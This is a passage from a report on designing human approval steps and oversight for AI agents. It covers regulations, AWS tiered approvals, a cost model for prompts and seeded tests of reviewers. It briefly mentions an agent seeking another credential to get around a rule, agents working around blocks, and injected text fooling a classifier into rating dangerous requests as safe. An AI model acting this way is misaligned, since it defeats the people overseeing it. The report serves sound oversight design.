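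The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Awareness may be a weak remedy, since the survey by Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about the risks were no more careful.

Article 14 sets a specific amount of friction in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In other cases, a developer could meet the requirement with anything from a prompt on every action to a well-monitored stop button, if it could show that the choice suited the risk.

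Many agents fall outside the article because it covers only high-risk uses. These include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and controlling safety in critical infrastructure, along with AI built into certain regulated products. The article would normally cover an agent that rejects job applications, but not one that repairs a car rental company's test environment, even if that agent could delete the company's customer records.

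The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Voluntary guidance and developers' rules

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) recommends that organisations require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions like permanently deleting data. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides where to put the checkpoints.

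AI developers have also written rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. At other times, Claude should look for ways to avoid delaying the work, such as making its choices easy to reverse or carrying on with something else while it waits for an answer. This is close to the rule for when a pause is worthwhile, but Claude has to estimate the risk of acting and the drawbacks of pausing for itself.

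Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. That requirement might have kept the PocketOS agent from looking for another credential. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around faithfulness to what people intend. The Spec normally treats people's instructions as the clearest sign of their intent. All these documents, like the instructions in the PocketOS and Yue incidents, only influence what a model tries to do.

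### Hints and tiers

The Model Context Protocol's hints help the software around a model decide when to ask for approval. A tool that changes things counts as possibly destructive unless its maker says otherwise. But the hints are often missing or wrong, and an application is free to ignore them. The protocol therefore doesn't require an application to ask before any particular deletion.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, goes further in its advice to customers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility:

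- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions run without approval.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions run, and an operator is told about them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so the agent can't skip them. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system should ask somebody else or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

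AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", but it suggests a stricter baseline than the three tiers. Only read-only actions run without approval, and even low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. If an agent makes 100 harmless, reversible edits a day, this baseline would produce 100 approval requests, while the three tiers would produce none. A company that followed the baseline could easily end up with the rubber-stamp approvals that AWS warns about.

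AWS is more precise about standing permissions. Each one should cover a specific command, type of input or resource, and somebody should be able to audit and revoke it. The riskiest actions should not be eligible for standing permission, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against approving all future operations of a given type, which would exclude the Python rules that many Claude Code users have written.

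It also advises against relying on a language model to decide an action's tier if the model receives the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker's text could cause it to classify a dangerous request as safe. Fixed rules should determine the final tier. Anthropic addresses the same risk differently, by withholding the web pages and files that the agent reads from its reviewer.

AWS proposes showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of its actions. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports including the history, but an agent's account of its own reasoning can mislead the reviewer.

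AWS tells companies to review their approval records for signs of fatigue and to adjust the tiers if they find any. It doesn't say how many prompts a reviewer can handle, or what share of dangerous requests a reviewer should catch.

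## How can an organisation set its friction and check that it works?

An organisation can set its friction by working through six steps in order:

1. List what its agents do and how often, using logs rather than memory.
2. Make actions undoable wherever saved copies, soft deletion or staging can do it.
3. Rank the remaining actions by expected loss.
4. Decide how many prompts each reviewer can answer with care.
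5. Choose a form of friction for each tier of actions, starting with the largest expected losses.
6. Measure whether the friction catches mistakes, and revise it.

The early steps reduce the number of actions that the later steps have to cover. If a company starts by choosing which actions need a confirmation prompt, its reviewers will have to check actions that could have been undone from a saved copy.

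Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and 80 of them are still irreversible after the second step. Anthropic found the same share, 0.8 percent, on its public API. A real company should count its own, because the share depends on the work its agents do.

The example needs three more assumptions. One irreversible call in 100 is harmful, which makes 80 harmful calls in 100 working days. Mistakes in the other 9,920 daily calls cost little, because somebody can reverse them. Staff time is worth a dollar a minute, as in the earlier examples.

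### Asking about every call, or only the irreversible ones

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short prompt and 33.2 seconds with a fuller one organised by consequence. At 16.3 seconds each, approving all 10,000 daily calls would take about 45 hours of work. The company would need six people who did nothing else, each answering more than 1,600 prompts a day. Approving only the 80 irreversible calls with the fuller prompt would take about 44 minutes, which four people could share at 20 prompts each.

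The table shows how many of the 80 harmful calls reviewers would catch in 100 days. The volunteers' rates come from Hossain and colleagues, and the testers' rates from Anthropic's study of approval prompts. The last row is a guess.

| Assumed catch rates | Asking about every call | Asking only about irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: 45% with the short prompt, 76% with the fuller one | 36 | 61 |
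| Paid testers: 5% after 50 or more prompts, 17% early on | 4 | 14 |
| In between: 10% and 50% | 8 | 40 |

Asking about every call does worse in each row. Even with equal catch rates, it would take 61 times as long to catch the same harmful calls. It would also stop more good work. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers given the short prompt refused 8.3 percent of harmless requests, which would be about 830 mistaken refusals a day here.

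These catch rates may not carry over to a real company. At 20 prompts a day, its reviewers would see a harmful request about once a week, far less often than the volunteers did, so they would be more likely to miss it. But unlike Anthropic's testers, they would be protecting systems they know. The rest of the example assumes that a reviewer with few prompts catches 50 percent of harmful requests, but the company would have to measure its own rate.

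### Ranking the 80 calls

Some of the 80 calls are more dangerous than others. Suppose they fall into three groups, with the error rates and losses below. The groups together still produce 80 harmful calls in 100 days.

| Action | Calls a day | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss per call | Loss a prompt prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine message to a customer | 60 | 0.5% | $50 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
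| Refund, or message with an attachment | 15 | 2% | $500 | $10 | $5 |
| Permanent deletion of live data | 5 | 4% | $5,000 | $200 | $100 |

A prompt that takes 33.2 seconds to review costs 55 cents, so it is worth having for refunds, attachments and deletions but not for routine messages. Dropping the 60 daily prompts for routine messages saves $33 a day in review time and adds $7.50 a day in expected losses. The remaining 20 prompts take 11 minutes a day.

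It can then choose a form of friction for each group. Routine messages go out without a prompt, and somebody reads a sample afterwards. Refunds and attachments get the fuller prompt. Deletions get the same prompt, but it goes to the person who runs the system, who is most likely to recognise the wrong database. Blocking deletions would be better if a correct deletion were worth less than about $105, because a block would also stop the half of the mistakes that the reviewer misses.

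### How many prompts one person can answer

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer and each level of risk. If requests exceed the maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This is safer than letting the queue grow, because reviewers with a long queue are tempted to clear it by approving everything.

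Nobody has established what the maximum should be. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 50 prompts and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a test set, 39 percent of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, which sent 72 percent of the actions, 22 percent of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation shows why a limit is useful, but the reviewer's decline is an assumption, so the result isn't evidence that the limit should be 50.

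A limit of about 25 prompts a day is a reasonable starting point. Clinicians who saw about 30 identity prompts per shift were still making fewer wrong-patient errors two years after the prompts began. Under this limit, one person could handle the company's 20 prompts and a few more on busy days.

The company can also remove prompts that no longer matter. In Wang and colleagues' model, where several agents share one person who answers their questions, an agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it. An approval queue can likewise drop a request when the agent changes its plan and no longer needs the action.

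### When the assumptions are wrong

Suppose the company's labels are wrong for 5 percent of irreversible calls, so that four of the 80 each day run without a prompt. If those four are no more dangerous than the rest, reviewers who see all the others catch 38 harmful calls in 100 days instead of 40. But the mislabelled calls could plausibly be unusually dangerous, because people tend to mislabel actions whose effects they haven't understood. If such calls contained a fifth of all the harm, reviewers would catch 32. That is still four times as many as they would catch with a prompt for every call and a 10 percent catch rate. Prompting for every call would catch more only if the mislabelled calls contained more than 80 percent of the harm.

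Five percent is optimistic for a company that relies on toolmakers' hints. In Waghmare and Sufi's comparison, about 14 percent of irreversible tools would have run without approval based on the hints, though that is a share of tools rather than calls.

Mislabelled calls are hard to find by random checks. Only about one in 2,500 of the calls that run without a prompt would be irreversible, so someone checking 100 of them each working day would find one about every five weeks. Checking each combination of tool and typical arguments once is much quicker, because a wrong label usually affects every call of that kind.

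If all the losses are ten times larger, a prompt on a routine message prevents $1.25 of expected loss and costs 55 cents. Adding prompts to all 60 messages would therefore gain about $42 a day, provided the reviewer still caught as many errors on the other 20 calls. The expected loss on those calls is now $11,500 a day, so each percentage point of the reviewer's catch rate is worth $115. If the extra prompts lowered that rate by even half a point, the company would lose $57.50 a day, which is more than the gain. It should give the messages to a different reviewer or leave them without a prompt.

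Larger losses can also justify a second approver for deletions. Suppose a second approver would catch 30 percent of the mistakes that the first one misses, and that the interruption and the wait cost $40 per deletion. With the original losses, the second approver prevents $30 of expected loss per deletion, which is less than the cost. With losses ten times larger, the second approver prevents $300 and is worth adding.

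An automated reviewer makes a bigger difference. If it stopped 80 percent of harmful calls, slightly less than Anthropic and OpenAI report for theirs, and blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones, it would stop 64 of the 80 harmful calls in 100 days. It would also block about 40 harmless calls a day, but the agent could work around most of these blocks.

The harmful calls that remain are probably harder to spot. If a person catches only 20 percent of them, a prompt prevents about 40 cents of expected loss on a refund or attachment, which is no longer enough to justify the prompt, and $8 on a deletion, which is. The company can cut its prompts from 20 a day to five. Its expected losses fall from about $590 a day, when a person reviewed 20 calls, to about $190.

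With so few prompts, the person would see a harmful deletion only about once in 25 working days, so ordinary work would tell the company almost nothing about how attentive that person is.

### What to measure

AWS recommends recording who made each decision, when and why, and monitoring the length of the approval queue. A company can get most of the measures it needs from these records, but any one measure can be misleading on its own.

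| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate in seeded tests | Reviewers approve most of the planted requests | The tests were too obscure |
| Refusals by type of action | Refusals of one type fall to almost none | The agent has improved |
| Time per decision | People answer a 30-second prompt in three seconds | They had already discussed the action |
| Prompts per reviewer | Someone is over the limit for several days | A one-off project |
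| Use of bypasses | More standing rules, or more sessions without checks | People use them only in test environments |
| Losses after approval | A reviewer approved an action that did damage | The prompt hid the relevant fact |

An organisation should also track bypasses, because the other measures don't detect them. A team that has switched off its prompts will have no slow decisions and no long queue. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions. One such rule can cancel every other safeguard, so an organisation should search its settings for these rules as well as count prompts.

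When something goes wrong, the company should also measure how long it takes to stop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this into the time until a monitor flags the problem, the time until a person looks at it, and the time until that person fixes it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The reviewer needed a quicker way to establish what was happening, or more authority to stop it, since starting the review sooner would have saved at most three minutes.

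### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, because the company knows the right answer. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays, and US regulators make clinical laboratories analyse samples whose contents are hidden from staff but known to the regulators. Pistillo and colleagues cite both as models for testing people who review AI agents. They know of no published test of the people who work with AI developers' own monitoring systems. Anthropic's study is the best published measurement of how people answer approval prompts, but its testers were not an organisation's own reviewers.

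Telling a very poor catch rate from a moderate one takes few tests. Suppose the company wants to know whether its reviewers catch 10 percent or 50 percent of harmful requests. It plants 13 harmful requests and concludes that the rate is 50 percent if reviewers catch at least four, and 10 percent otherwise. This conclusion has a 3 percent chance of being wrong if the true rate is 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance if it is 50 percent.

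Thirteen tests are too few to give a precise figure, however. If the reviewers caught six, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 75 percent. To tell 40 percent from 50 percent with the same confidence, the company would need about 265 tests. To compare the start of a shift with the end, it would also need a separate set of tests for each.

The tests should be spread out. If the company planted all 13 on one day, they would make up more than a third of that day's prompts, and reviewers would soon notice. Planting one a week would take three months but would barely change what reviewers expect to see. The tests should also vary, since 13 copies of the same request would mostly measure whether reviewers recognise that request.

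Each test needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers may agree more or less than that, but if the answer to a test depends on the reviewer's attitude to risk, the test will measure that attitude. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past cases as well. People with plenty of time first work out the right answer, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

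### Limits of testing staff

Seeded tests involve deceiving employees, so a company should tell its reviewers in advance that it runs them and how it uses the results, but not when the tests will happen. Telling them makes the tests less realistic. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A low detection rate is therefore more informative than a high one.

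Approving a planted request must never cause damage, so the company should change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. It should also tell reviewers that the request was a test as soon as they have decided on it. Otherwise they may waste an hour investigating it, or learn to dismiss real attacks as tests.

There are also too few results to judge individual reviewers. If four reviewers share 13 tests, most of them get three each. Someone who catches half of all harmful requests would miss all three one time in eight. Disciplining someone for that would be unfair, and it would encourage the others to refuse anything unusual. If most of the team misses the same request, the cause is more likely to be a prompt that doesn't show the danger or a workload that leaves no time to read it.

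### When to change the friction

If the catch rate is low, the company should first remove prompts for actions with small expected losses and improve the rest. Adding prompts is usually a mistake, since it would probably lower the catch rate further. If reviewers still miss most planted deletions, the company should use a block, narrower permissions or an automated reviewer instead of relying on the prompt.

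Adding friction makes sense when an agent gets a new tool, a broader permission or a new model, at least until somebody has checked its first actions. Measured error rates can also justify it. The company in the example could read six sent messages a day, or 600 in 100 days, and should find about three harmful ones if its 0.5 percent estimate is right. A prompt on these messages would become worthwhile at an error rate of 2.2 percent, so finding more than 13 harmful messages would be a reason to consider adding one.

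Deciding on such triggers in advance is better than waiting for a crisis. Roytburg reports that when Amazon announced its "controlled friction" after a week of outages, the executive responsible acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

Meta has published one of the few detailed accounts of removing friction in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves some code changes without a human reviewer. A model ranks every change by its risk of causing an incident. When Meta raised the limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, RADAR's approval rate reached about 60 percent. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes.

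An AI tool at Meta that makes code changes must qualify for this treatment separately for each type of task. Over the previous 60 days, the task must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have reversed or rejected its changes. It must also have produced enough changes to make that record meaningful. Meta still caps how many changes can go through each day, bans some tasks permanently, and can pause any task that causes an incident.

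Engineers reversed changes accepted by RADAR a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so these rates don't show that automated review is safer than human review. A fairer comparison would randomly assign changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles to either people or RADAR. Meta can also reverse most bad code changes quickly, so its experience is a better guide for an agent's reversible actions than for permanent deletions.

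Other companies can copy the staged approach. A prompt is a good candidate for removal if somebody has tested a way to undo the action, or if the time the prompt takes is worth more than the loss it prevents, even under pessimistic assumptions. The company can first remove the prompt for a random half of cases and compare the results. A long run of approvals is not enough reason to remove a prompt, because careful and careless reviewers both approve almost everything.

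A low number of incidents does not show that the risk is low, especially where a rare mistake could be enormous. Suppose one deletion in 2,000 would destroy something worth $2 million. That adds $1,000 to the expected loss of every deletion, five times the $200 in the example. At five deletions a day, the company makes about 1,250 in a working year and has a 54 percent chance of avoiding such a loss that year. Incidents can also go unnoticed, as the Philadelphia police tip did. Before removing friction from its most dangerous actions, the company should test whether it could recover from the worst damage that the agent's permissions allow.
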